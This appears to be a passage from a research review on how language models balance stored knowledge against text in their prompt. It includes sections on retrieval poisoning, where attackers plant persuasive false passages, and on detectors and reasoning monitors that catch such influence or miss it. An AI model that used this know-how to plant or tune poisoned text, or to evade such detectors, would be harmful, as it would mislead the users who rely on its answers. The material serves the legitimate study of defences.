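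Steering towards the tool worked in Gemma. Among cases where the model had kept its memory answer, the share that followed the tool rose from 0.03 to 0.28 (from about 1 case in 40 to 11 in 40). Even in Gemma, many replies changed to something that was neither answer, since the share that kept the memory answer fell by 0.53, more than the share that followed the tool rose.

The researchers tried several layers, strengths and sets of features, but steering towards memory at the last position of the prompt never gained more than 0.05, or two cases, in either model. Strong edits made the models follow the tool less often, but the models then gave a third answer instead of the stored one.

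The limit of 0.05 applies only to edits at the last position. When Varlamov and colleagues edited the tool output's own tokens, the gain was 0.10 in Gemma and 0.125 in Llama, and the text stayed fluent. Stronger edits in Gemma gained up to 0.175 after a manual check, but a third of the replies broke down into repeated formatting. Other replies falsely attributed the memory answer to the tool, so edits this strong were corrupting how the model processed the tool output.

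Varlamov and colleagues suggest that the model rereads the tool output at every step of its reply, so an edit can suppress copying but can't supply a missing fact. They contrast this with ordinary question answering, where SpARE had worked in both directions. But a retrieved passage also stays in the prompt, so rereading alone doesn't explain the difference. The tool tests also used instruct models and a different reply format, and the sample was small, with 40 cases from an earlier version of the benchmark.

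Of the 80 features that were most informative in Gemma, only five concerned particular people or facts. The features linked to following the tool mostly concerned reading and quoting, while those linked to memory included a group about evidence, certainty and error. Features like these could make the model more doubtful without raising the score of Paris. The features were labeled automatically, and the labels are often unreliable, so this evidence is only suggestive.

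Some methods can steer a model towards memory. The fine-tuned Llama had a pair accuracy of 83%, so it gave the right memory answer at least 83% of the time at the memory setting. PH3 and JuICE also made memory answers substantially more common by changing attention heads.

### Whether the model normally uses the direction

Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a change along a direction, but the model may not use that direction when nobody intervenes. This is especially uncertain if researchers found the direction by searching for one that changes the answer.

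An invented example shows how a direction can steer a model that doesn't normally use it to choose. Suppose the stream has two numbers. The first is 2 when the model is told to use the passage and 0 when it is told to ignore it, but no later layer uses this number. The second is always 0, but later layers would favour the passage if it rose. A direction that points equally along both has a value of about 1.4 in the "use" run and 0 in the "ignore" run. Copying the 1.4 into the "ignore" run changes its stream from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The model then switches to the passage's answer, Lyon, because the second number has risen, although that number plays no part in its normal choice.

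Minder and colleagues found that versions of Llama whose values along the direction differed more between the two instructions also had higher pair accuracy, with a correlation of 0.908. This correlation is across versions of the model, not individual answers, and it wouldn't reveal the problem in the example, where the value also differs between instructions. The patching result for layers 12 to 16 is stronger evidence that the model uses this part of the network, because it involved no learned direction. The transfer to models without fine-tuning makes it less likely that fine-tuning created the mechanism.

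Minder and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. Changing the stream by the same amount along many random directions would show whether any disturbance of that size can switch the answer. Even if none of them did, the model might not normally use the learned direction. To test this, researchers could measure the stream's value along that direction on conflict prompts, without instructions or steering, and check whether it predicts which answer the model gives. As with source probes, the questions should be about equally familiar subjects.

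SpARE comes closer to passing the second test because it selects features by how they vary with the model's choices. However, a convincing direction would need to affect those choices as well as predict them, and the single-feature results in Gemma show that a feature can predict them well but have little effect on them.

Such a direction could also help compare models. Because the raw values differ so much between Llama and Gemma, one could measure where ordinary conflict prompts fall between each model's own memory and context settings. If the prompts consistently fell nearer the context setting in more susceptible models, the direction would plausibly be part of the reason for their susceptibility.

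## Internal signals when retrieved passages are poisoned

Most of the experiments so far gave the model one false passage and scored a short answer. A retrieval system usually supplies five or ten passages, some of which an attacker may have planted, and the model replies in full sentences. Attackers also write their passages to persuade. Each one must seem relevant enough for the search component to select it and must support the attacker's answer.

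The other passages may contradict the planted ones, so the model can often copy the true answer instead of recalling it. These true passages seem to offer some protection. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) put one planted passage among ten and tested five models. The models gave the attacker's answer to 5–11% of questions from Natural Questions and 17–29% of questions from RealtimeQA, which covers recent news. Models in Jeripity Venkata's test saw only a single false sentence and gave its answer at least 85% of the time. The models and questions also differed between the two tests, so the true passages may explain only part of this gap.

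Researchers who study poisoned retrieval mostly want to detect attacks, so they label examples by whether someone planted the text. The two detection studies below don't report checking what the models could answer without the passages. Some of their examples may therefore involve a conflict between passages but no stored answer.

### A classifier that reads every layer

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, trained a classifier on activations from every layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. It works like a source probe but is much more complex than logistic regression. A ResNet18, a type of network originally designed for images, turns the activations into a vector, and training moves vectors of the same class closer together. Each training step uses three examples, two from one class and one from the other:

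loss = max(*d*(same) − *d*(other) + margin, 0)

Here *d*(same) is the distance between the two examples that share a class, and *d*(other) is the distance from one of them to the example from the other class. If the margin is 1.0, *d*(same) is 0.5 and *d*(other) is 1.2, the loss is 0.3. With the same margin and *d*(same), the loss is zero when *d*(other) is at least 1.5. RevPRAG classifies a new reply by giving it the label of the closest vector in a set of labelled examples.

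The researchers took 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and planted text for half of them. They used 70% of the questions for training, 20% for testing and 10% as the labelled examples. RevPRAG caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned replies across five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct replies, and the rate was at most 2.5% in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

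These rates come from an easier task than a working system would face. The poisoned class contains only replies that gave the attacker's answer, and the clean class contains only correct replies to accurate text. The test therefore leaves out failed attacks and wrong answers unrelated to an attack. In the main test, the researchers planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five, which means many poisoned prompts may have contained no true passage. Detection was about as good with one planted text, at 97.0% to 98.9% in the three models they tried.

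The planted text may also be recognisable without looking inside the model. Tan and colleagues compared RevPRAG with a classifier that uses only the retrieved text. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, RevPRAG caught 97.3% of poisoned replies from Llama3-8B with a 1.7% false alarm rate, and the text classifier caught 95.6% with a 1.8% rate. On the other two datasets, the text classifier raised six to seven times as many false alarms as RevPRAG, so using the activations did help there.

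RevPRAG performed much worse as a baseline in *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) than in Tan and colleagues' original tests. Its AUC was 0.75 on 2Wiki, 0.71 on HotpotQA and 0.74 on MuSiQue, all sets of multi-step questions. Tan and colleagues report detection and false-alarm rates instead of AUC. For a detector with only yes-or-no output, the AUC is the average of the share of poisoned replies it catches and the share of clean replies it leaves alone, so their rates for Llama3-8B on HotpotQA correspond to an AUC of about 0.98.

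Ren and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.76 for RevPRAG on HotpotQA. If both figures come from RevPRAG's yes-or-no labels, it caught about 89% of the poisoned replies but also flagged about 46% of the clean ones, so most of the decline would come from false alarms.

One likely reason is that the later study used ordinary search results as clean examples, apparently including some that led the model to a wrong answer. The later study also kept failed attacks. It planted two of the five passages, but this probably matters less, because RevPRAG did well with two planted texts in the original tests. The implementation may also differ. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against poisoning and found no public code for RevPRAG.

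### Attention that gathers on planted passages

Ren and colleagues proposed a detector, D-SCAN, after analysing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2Wiki. They retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each question and made a poisoned version of each set by replacing two passages with planted ones. The model then wrote ten replies to each prompt.

With contradictory planted passages in the prompt, the model gave a higher average probability to the tokens it wrote, and its ten replies were more alike. Ren and colleagues call this blind confidence and argue that detectors looking for uncertain answers will miss such attacks.

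They then measured how much attention each passage receives while the model writes. For each passage, they add up the attention from every token of the reply to every token of the passage, and divide by the passage's length. Dividing each result by the total for all the passages gives weights that add up to one. The document entropy is

*H* = −(*w*₁ ln *w*₁ + *w*₂ ln *w*₂ + … + *w*₅ ln *w*₅)

where *w*₁ is the first passage's weight, and so on. If all five weights are 0.2, the entropy is 1.61, the highest value possible with five passages. If the weights are 0.45, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 1.18. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of passages, which falls from 5 to about 3.2.

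Attention was spread fairly evenly in the clean prompts, but in the poisoned prompts its entropy was lower and more of it went to the planted passages. Ren and colleagues call this attention collapse. D-SCAN is a linear classifier that uses the entropy, variance and density of attention, measured across passages and across single tokens. The table gives the AUC for D-SCAN, for versions of it that use less information, and for three other detectors.

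| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten replies per question | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| D-SCAN, one reply per question | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| D-SCAN without passage-level measures | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| D-SCAN without token-level measures | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ReDeEP | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked directly | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

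ReDeEP is a weak comparison because it assumes that the passages are correct. Qwen2.5-7B, which only had to judge whether the context was poisoned, did better than RevPRAG on all three datasets, although larger Qwen models did worse.

Ren and colleagues conclude from the two reduced versions that attention across passages is the main signal. That fits the results on 2Wiki, where leaving out the passage-level measures lowers performance the most. On HotpotQA, leaving out the token-level measures lowers it more, and on MuSiQue the two versions differ by less than 0.01.

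### Whether the attention decides the answer

D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to produce the attacker's answer, though it did better on successful ones. Ren and colleagues present this as a strength because operators can catch an attack that did no visible harm. But the result also weakens their claim that attacks succeed by hijacking attention, since the model can evidently attend heavily to a planted passage and still give a different answer.

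A head that attends to a word can lower that word's score, as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small does, and later feed-forward layers can still change the outcome. Choudhary and colleagues, who had found uneven attention in poisoned prompts a year earlier, say they don't treat attention as a causal measure.

Failed attacks do help test whether the concentrated attention is just a result of copying. When the model writes "Lyon", its retrieval heads should attend to "Lyon" in the passage. In a failed attack, the model doesn't adopt the planted answer, yet the attention is still concentrated. However, a reply might mention the planted claim to reject it, which would also draw attention to the passage.

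Changing the attention is a better test of cause. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) blocks attention between retrieved passages, so a planted passage can't affect how the model processes the others. This substantially reduced the attacks' success and often improved accuracy. Attention between passages therefore contributes to the attacks, but D-SCAN measures a different kind of attention, from the reply to the passages. One could test Ren and colleagues' explanation by evening out that attention without removing any passage, then checking whether the model still gives the attacker's answer.

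### Two true passages might look the same

Document entropy doesn't depend on which passages receive the attention. If the weights of 0.45 and 0.40 belong to two true passages that name Paris, and the other three passages are about French rivers, the entropy is still 1.18.

Planted passages state an answer outright, while ordinary search results for a multi-step question often don't. The clean and poisoned prompts may therefore differ in whether any passage contains an explicit answer, as well as in whether the text is true. That could also explain the higher confidence, since copying a stated answer is easier than piecing one together.

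Ren and colleagues report no control for this. A suitable control would replace the same two passages with equally fluent ones of the same length that support the *true* answer. If entropy fell as much, D-SCAN would be detecting passages that state an answer, true or false.

Choudhary and colleagues use a filter that removes passages that receive unusually high attention. They acknowledge that if very few true passages contain the right answer, those passages may attract high attention and the filter may remove them. On clean prompts, the filter lowered accuracy by about 4% to 6% on average, so it probably does remove some useful passages.

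Passage length is another problem. Kumar and Sahaym found that the clean passages in the data used to test D-SCAN were all 100 words long, while the planted ones had about 119 to 162 words. Word count alone separated them with an AUC of 0.999, better than D-SCAN itself. Length can't easily explain why the planted passages received more attention, because attention is divided by passage length, which works against longer passages. But the token-level measures could still reflect prompt length, which may account for part of D-SCAN's accuracy.

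Choudhary and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't depend on length. In two of the three versions of their score, only the 5 or 10 most-attended tokens in each passage count, so a longer passage gains no advantage. Given one clean and one poisoned set of passages, they guessed that the set with more uneven attention was poisoned. Averaged over all versions and models, they were right 78% of the time, where chance is 50%, counting only attacks that had succeeded. (They couldn't read GPT-4o's attention, so they used Mistral-7B's instead.)

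Uneven attention also stops being a useful signal when most of the passages are planted. Attention spread equally over five planted passages has an entropy of 1.61, the same as over five true ones. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) shows a similar failure in detectors that compare passages by other means. Two of them had an AUC of 0.999 with one planted passage but 0.46 with five, slightly worse than guessing.

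A high AUC doesn't show how well a detector performs at the threshold an operator chooses. In one of Kumar and Sahaym's tests, which changed only the length of the planted passages, their own detector had an AUC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of those passages at its fixed threshold. They note that the D-SCAN paper gives no false-alarm rate.

### Following the influence through written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a falsehood in the prompt can influence the answer through that reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) studied this in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, using 8,627 multiple-choice questions. They added one misleading sentence after the options, so their prompts are closer to laboratory prompts than to poisoned retrieval.

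The sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion such as "The correct answer is D." The models tested were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (R1-14B), gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often each model switched to the wrong option, counting only questions it had answered correctly without the sentence. The last two show how often the model's final reply didn't mention the sentence, on a subset of 1,153 questions.

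| Model | Switched after claim | Switched after assertion | Claim unmentioned | Assertion unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 58.2% | 66.6% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35.6% | 55.5% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% | 43.5% | 52% | 87% |

The switching rates are close to susceptibility as defined here, although they include some chance switches because the models' answers vary between samples. In a check on 444 questions, R1-14B moved to the same wrong option only 5.2% of the time when it answered again without any misleading sentence.

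The bare assertion was more effective in all three models. This doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues' results with fluent passages, because the clinical claim doesn't name an option. The model has to work out which option the claim supports, whereas it can copy the asserted answer directly. The assertion's effect also depended on its stated source. It raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 points when it cited an authority such as a clinical guideline, but by only 4 when it cited the patient.

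To see when the influence enters the reasoning, Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 pieces of reasoning in which R1-14B reached the wrong option without mentioning the sentence, 20 for each type. They then did the following:

1. Cut the reasoning off after every fourth sentence.
2. Attach each shortened version to the same question without the misleading sentence.
3. Let the model continue from there 30 times, and count how often it chooses the wrong option.

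This resembles patching, but it moves text instead of activations between prompts. Since the misleading sentence is gone, it can affect the new answers only through the reasoning the model has already written. The wrong option typically reached a probability of 50% about 35% of the way through the reasoning after a clinical claim, and 72% of the way through after a bare assertion.

A false claim about the facts apparently changes the reasoning early, and the answer follows from that reasoning. The later rise after a bare assertion would fit a model that reasons fairly normally and then takes the asserted answer from the prompt near the end. But models often commit to an answer late anyway, and the researchers did not compare these cases with reasoning from prompts without a misleading sentence. They also used only one model, and only cases in which the sentence had a clear effect.

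Written reasoning can also help to detect the influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad had GPT-4.1-mini look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence, with a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. It caught 46% of these answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, or 78% when its instructions described typical signs of such influence. With the same instructions, it caught at most 32% from any model's final reply. The researchers had written those instructions using the same data, so the 78% may not hold for new questions. GPT-5.4 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so an outside monitor could read only its reply.

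## Controlled comparisons of how training changes the mechanism

Models from different companies differ in training data, vocabulary, architecture, size and later tuning. If one model repeats false statements from its context more often than another, any of these differences could be the reason, and a difference between their attention heads might not be the cause. Researchers can rule out many of these explanations by comparing models that differ only in their training.

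Researchers can train small models from scratch and change one property of the data at a time. This shows which properties cause a change in the mechanism, though only in models far smaller than a commercial chatbot. Researchers can also compare a base model with its instruct version. The two share an architecture, vocabulary and pretraining, so any difference must come from the later training. That training usually changes many things at once, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

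### Copying and storage in models trained on pictures

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on pictures instead of facts. Each sequence contained eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth picture that the model had to label. Every type of character kept the same label throughout training. In most sequences the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could either copy the label from the sequence or store it in its weights.

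The researchers tested copying with new characters and random labels, and storage with familiar characters that didn't appear earlier in the sequence. Copying improved and storage got worse when characters recurred more often within a sequence, and when there were more types of character, so that each one was rare. Copying also improved when a character's label varied from one sequence to another, which makes a stored label less useful.

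No model did both well until the researchers made some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the item ranked *r* is proportional to 1/*r*^*α*. When *α* is 1, the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the most common, which is roughly true of words in natural languages. With this amount of skew, the models stored labels for the ten most common characters and could still copy labels for new ones, but they never memorised labels for the rare characters. This fits Yu and colleagues' results for common and rare countries.

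Chan and colleagues stopped after about 500,000 training steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps and found that copying appeared and then slowly faded, even though it was enough to solve every training example. Meanwhile, storage improved and the training error kept falling. Copying also faded in deeper models. An *α* of 1 delayed the fading, but with an *α* of 2 copying never appeared. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the fading.

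### What changes inside when copying fades

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading in a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. One of their tests resembles a knowledge conflict. For example, if the model had learned to label character X as 24 and Y as 25, the test sequence paired X with 25 and Y with 24, and the model then had to label X. Early in training it answered 25, copied from the sequence. Later it answered 24, the label from training.

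The model did little better than chance when the right label was missing from the sequence, so the later answer wasn't pure recall. The model's weights linked X to 24, but it still had to use attention to find 24 among the earlier labels and copy it.

The heads first formed the usual induction pair across the two layers. The second-layer heads hardly changed after that, but the first-layer heads began attending to their own position instead of the previous one, which redirected the second-layer heads to the label from training.

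The researchers confirmed this by exchanging weights between stages of training. Giving earlier versions of the model the second layer from the end of training barely changed their behaviour, except at the very start. Once the researchers froze the first layer, the behaviour stopped changing. Studying only the heads that write the answer would therefore have shown the same heads still copying labels, but not why the behaviour switched.

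Singh and colleagues also propose a simple equation for why copying can develop first and still lose:

loss = (copying error + *μ*) × storage error + penalty for keeping both

Copying develops first because it is quicker to learn. If *μ* is 0.1, even perfect copying leaves the first part of the loss at 0.1 times the storage error, so training keeps improving storage, and the penalty then eliminates copying. If *μ* is 0, perfect copying reduces the first part of the loss to zero, and copying can last.

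To remove this disadvantage in the real model, the researchers made the matching picture in the sequence identical to the one in the question, instead of a different drawing of the same character. Copying then persisted in both the two-layer model and a 12-layer one. Names in text usually reappear unchanged, so language models may be less likely to lose copying than the results with varied drawings suggest.

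### Invented biographies

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, moved from pictures to text and tested conflicts directly. They trained an eight-layer transformer on the birth dates, birth cities, universities and majors of 50,000 invented people. Every 100 steps they ran three tests:

1. For recall, the model completed a sentence about a person from the training data, with no passage.
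2. For copying, it answered about a person it had never seen, using a passage about that person and two others.
3. For conflicts, it answered about a person from the training data after reading a passage with altered facts.

The training, passage and test sentences all used different wording, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall but not to copy, and it always gave the memory answer in conflicts. In the next version, each document had two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order. The model could now copy a fact when it came up for the second time, and it learned to copy before it learned to recall. (*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) likewise found that repetition within a sequence made in-context learning appear about four times sooner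 in a different task.)

When the passage contradicted a stored fact, this model consistently gave the passage's answer, even though it assigned the right answer a probability of 99.8% on average when there was no passage. Storing a fact firmly is therefore not enough to stop a model from copying a false answer. Copying had never given the wrong answer in this model's training data.

Kim and colleagues then altered 1% of the facts in the earlier paragraph about each person and left the later paragraph correct, so copying could be right at most 99% of the time. Once recall became more accurate than that, relying on recall lowered the training error. Consistent with this, the model gave context answers early in training and shifted towards memory answers later.

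As the model developed this resistance, it also became much worse at copying facts about people it had never seen. Even for these people, the last position gradually attended less to the answer in the passage and more to the person's name, for which the weights stored no answer. A skewed distribution, with an *α* of 1, prevented much of this decline. The table shows accuracy on the copying test at the end of training.

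| Facts altered in the earlier paragraph | All people equally common | Skewed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With skew and 1% errors, the model moved towards memory answers for the most common 5% of people but kept giving context answers for the rarest 5%, sometimes even when it could recall their details. Skew without errors didn't produce this pattern, and the model favoured the passage however confident it was in the stored fact.

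The balance between copying and recall depends on the set-up. With 100,000 or 200,000 people instead of 50,000, the model learned to copy but never became good at recall. Recall also failed when *α* was 2, whereas in the 2023 picture experiments such strong skew left models with storage but no copying. The way recall was scored may explain much of this difference. With an *α* of 2, the ten most common people account for about 94% of mentions, so a model could know them well and still fail a test on 200 people drawn at random from 50,000.

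Real models showed a similar sequence. Kim and colleagues used questions about capital cities to test saved versions of Pythia from different stages of pretraining. Models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters first favoured the passage and then relied more on memory, and the largest ended up relying on memory the most. OLMo-7B followed the same course. Nobody varied the training data in these models, so the results support this order of events but don't show what caused it.

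The experiments with invented biographies show a causal effect, at least in a small model. Two models with the same architecture and equally well-stored facts can differ greatly in susceptibility because only one was trained on text with occasional contradictions. The amount of useful context during training may also matter. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) argues that longer, informative training contexts make a model learn to depend on the context instead of storing the information.

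### Instruction tuning can shift the balance either way

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B on Tulu, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. The share of answers about capitals that came from the context rose from 5% to 78% in Pythia and from 39% to 72% in OLMo.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in three published pairs of base and instruct models. They used facts from ParaConflict and again presented each falsehood both as a bare sentence and in a fluent supporting passage. The table shows the share of context answers.

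| Model | Bare sentence, base | Bare sentence, instruct | Supporting passage, base | Supporting passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The instruct models were much less likely than the base models to repeat a falsehood from a bare sentence, but nearly as likely to repeat it from a supporting passage. Some instruct models also gave neither the false answer nor the true one more often. In Gemma this happened on 48 of 870 prompts, far too few to explain a 50-point drop in how often it repeated the falsehood.

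These rates don't quite measure susceptibility, because Pandere and colleagues selected facts by the length of their answers and don't report removing facts the models didn't know. Both models in each pair received identical text, without the chat formatting that instruct models normally get. That makes the comparison fair, but the instruct models might behave differently in a chat.

The two studies may disagree partly because their prompts differ. Kim and colleagues asked questions, while the bare-sentence prompts repeat the start of the false sentence, which encourages the model to copy its ending by induction. Base Pythia-6.9B gave the context answer about 70% of the time on Ortu and colleagues' repeated-sentence prompts, but 5% of the time on Kim and colleagues' questions. Training has more room to shift a model towards the kind of answer the base model rarely gives.

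The tuning data probably matters too. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on text in the prompt, and suggests that models therefore learn to give such text less weight. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), earlier work found that fine-tuning a model on answers it already knows makes it rely more on memory. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) proposes supplying relevant text with each training response to encourage models to rely more on context.

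Kim and colleagues tested the effect of tuning data more directly by fine-tuning their small models on facts about 1,000 people for 500 steps, varying only the rate of errors. A model that had learned from inconsistent documents answered from memory less often after tuning on clean data. Tuning on inconsistent data had the opposite effect on a model that had learned from clean documents, especially for facts it knew well. Knowing that a model is instruction-tuned therefore does little to predict its susceptibility unless one also knows what the tuning data contained.

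### The same heads before and after tuning

Pandere and colleagues asked whether tuning makes different heads important (rewiring) or changes how much influence the same heads have (gating, or reweighting). Earlier work on other tasks had found both. Fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects, but in arithmetic it kept the important components and changed the connections between them.

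The researchers compared the ten most important heads in each base model with the ten most important in its instruct version. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of different heads across the two lists. For example, two lists that share eight heads contain 12 different heads, for an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. They decided in advance that an overlap above 0.6 would count as the same circuit and one below 0.3 as a new circuit.

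Ranking heads by how much a small change in their output would affect the logit gap gave overlaps of 0.67 to 0.82. Ranking them by how much they directly add to each answer gave average overlaps of 0.74 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.82 in Gemma. Qwen's average only just reaches the threshold, and its memory heads alone had an overlap of 0.54. Even that is far above chance, since randomly chosen lists would rarely share more than one head. The important heads also stayed in the later layers, and their median position moved by at most two layers.

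To check whether the heads kept their roles, Pandere and colleagues calculated a superposition index for each one:

*S* = (*c* − *m*) / (|*c*| + |*m*|)

Here *c* is how strongly the head pulls towards the context answer, and *m* is how strongly it pulls towards the memory answer. If *c* is 3 and *m* is 1, the head scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The score is 1 for a pure context head, −1 for a pure memory head, and 0 for a head that supports both equally.

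Only two or three heads per family switched sides after tuning. But the index measures the balance between a head's two pulls, not their size. Pulls of 0.3 and 0.1 also give 0.5, so a head could lose nine-tenths of its strength without changing its score. The average index moved by −0.009, +0.003 and −0.046 in the three families. These changes are too small to account for falls of 41 to 50 points in context answers. The second is also a move away from memory, although Pandere and colleagues describe the result as a slight reweighting towards it.

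The connections between components changed more than the heads did. Among the 50 most important connections, overlap was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. Only Llama passed the threshold for unchanged wiring, and no model fell low enough to count as rewired. The overlap depends on how many connections are counted. It was 0.67 in all three models for the top ten, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 for the top 1,000. The method required prompts that differ in only one place, so Pandere and colleagues could study connections only for the bare sentences.

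### Removing the heads in both versions

In the causal test, the researchers changed either the five strongest context heads or the five strongest memory heads in each of six models. They amplified the heads, replaced their output with an average, or set it to zero, and predicted each time whether context answers would become more or less common. All 36 predictions (two groups of heads, three changes, six models) were correct.

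Pandere and colleagues compare this to 36 coin tosses, which would all come up heads about once in 69 billion attempts. But the tests aren't independent, because averaging an attention head's output and setting it to zero are two ways of removing the same head, and each instruct model inherits most of its important heads from its base model. The researchers had also chosen the heads for their estimated effect on the same choice between answers.

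The size of the effects is more informative. This table shows the effect of replacing the output of the five context heads with its average. Each share is the drop in a model's rate of context answers divided by its original rate.

| Model | Base, points lost | Base, share of context answers lost | Instruct, points lost | Instruct, share of context answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 | 46% | 10 | 38% |
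| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41 | 64% | 12 | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83 | 95% | 34 | 92% |

Doing the same to five random heads from the later layers changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. With the selected heads, the rate fell by fewer points in the instruct models than in the base models, but the instruct models gave far fewer context answers to begin with. As a share of those answers, the drop was nearly as large as in the base models. This is good evidence that the copying that remains after tuning still depends on a few strong heads. The evidence for memory heads is weaker. Removing them raised the rate of context answers by 4 to 25 points, but in both versions of Llama at least one random set of heads had as large an effect.

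Pandere and colleagues also checked their ranking of heads with path patching. The two rankings were positively correlated in all six models (0.62 to 0.85), but no single correlation was statistically significant. Correlations that high across 20 heads would normally be significant, so the test may have used fewer data points.

The models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the prompts cover a narrow range of facts. Because every answer had to be a single token, questions about which sport an athlete plays make up 70% of the prompts for Llama and Qwen and 61% for Gemma. Li and colleagues found heads in Gemma-2b that changed role depending on whether the prompt was a bare sentence or a supporting passage, so the heads that matter for athletes may not be those that matter for other subjects, such as company founders.

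### If training changes only the strength

Reweighting could produce both greater resistance to a bare sentence and almost none to a supporting passage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a base model reads "The capital of France is Lyon", and the context heads add 4.0 to Lyon's lead over Paris while the memory heads subtract 2.5. Tuning then multiplies the context heads' contribution by 0.7 and the memory heads' by 1.2. A fluent passage doubles the context heads' contribution.

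| Version and text | Context heads | Memory heads | Gap | Lyon's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, bare sentence | +4.0 | −2.5 | +1.5 | 82% |
| Instruct, bare sentence | +2.8 | −3.0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Base, fluent passage | +8.0 | −2.5 | +5.5 | 99.6% |
| Instruct, fluent passage | +5.6 | −3.0 | +2.6 | 93% |

The instruct model switches to Paris after the bare sentence and stays with Lyon after the passage. It can do this without a separate component that measures how well the text supports its claim.

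Pandere and colleagues didn't measure such multipliers, however. They infer reweighting because the answers changed while the important heads stayed mostly the same. The 2025 picture experiments show another way this could happen. In those experiments, the heads that wrote the answer barely changed, but earlier heads redirected them. Later feed-forward layers could also have started adding more support for stored facts. Swapping weights between a base model and its instruct version, one group of layers at a time, could show which layers are responsible for the change.

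If the same heads still control the choice after instruction tuning, methods for controlling them should carry over from base models to instruct models. Pandere and colleagues expect this of pruning and steering but didn't test it. Earlier results offer some support. Minder and colleagues' steering direction worked in both the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads had similar scores before and after instruction tuning. The strength of an intervention would still need adjusting for each version, since removing five heads caused a drop of 83 points in Gemma's base model and 34 in its instruct model.

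A comparison of susceptibility would also need to measure how much the heads contribute on identical prompts, since a resistant model and a susceptible one could have almost the same list of important heads. If tuning leaves the copying heads in place, more tuning could strengthen them again. In Kim and colleagues' small model, 500 training steps on error-free text were enough to weaken a preference for memory that had formed during pretraining. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own accurate documents might similarly make the chatbot more likely to copy false claims from its context.

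## Comparisons across model families and sizes

Llama, Qwen and Ministral models don't share a pretrained starting point, as a base model and its instruct version do, so differences in their internals are harder to connect to differences in their answers. Suppose model A gives the false answer on 70% of the facts it has stored and model B on 40%, and that context heads add 4.0 to the logit gap in A and 2.8 in B. It would be hard to tell whether the smaller contribution from B's context heads explains its lower rate of false answers.

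### What an explanation would have to show

To show that the context heads explain the 30-point difference, researchers would need to meet four conditions:

1. They measure the same internal quantity in each model, in units that mean the same thing in both.
2. The quantity predicts susceptibility across models, on facts they didn't use to find it.
3. The difference in susceptibility shrinks when they intervene to make the quantity equal. If multiplying the output of A's context heads by 0.7 lowers A's susceptibility from 70% to 45%, the heads account for 25 of the 30 points.
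4. The result holds when they change the wording, subject and length of the prompt.

A correlation alone would be weak evidence. If susceptibility changes with model size, it will correlate with almost all of the many other quantities that grow with size. Models from one family also resemble each other, so seven Pythia models provide less evidence than seven models from different teams.

The intervention also needs controls, such as scaling other heads in A by the same amount. Strengthening B's context heads to A's level should make B more susceptible.

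### Thirty-one models and six kinds of fact

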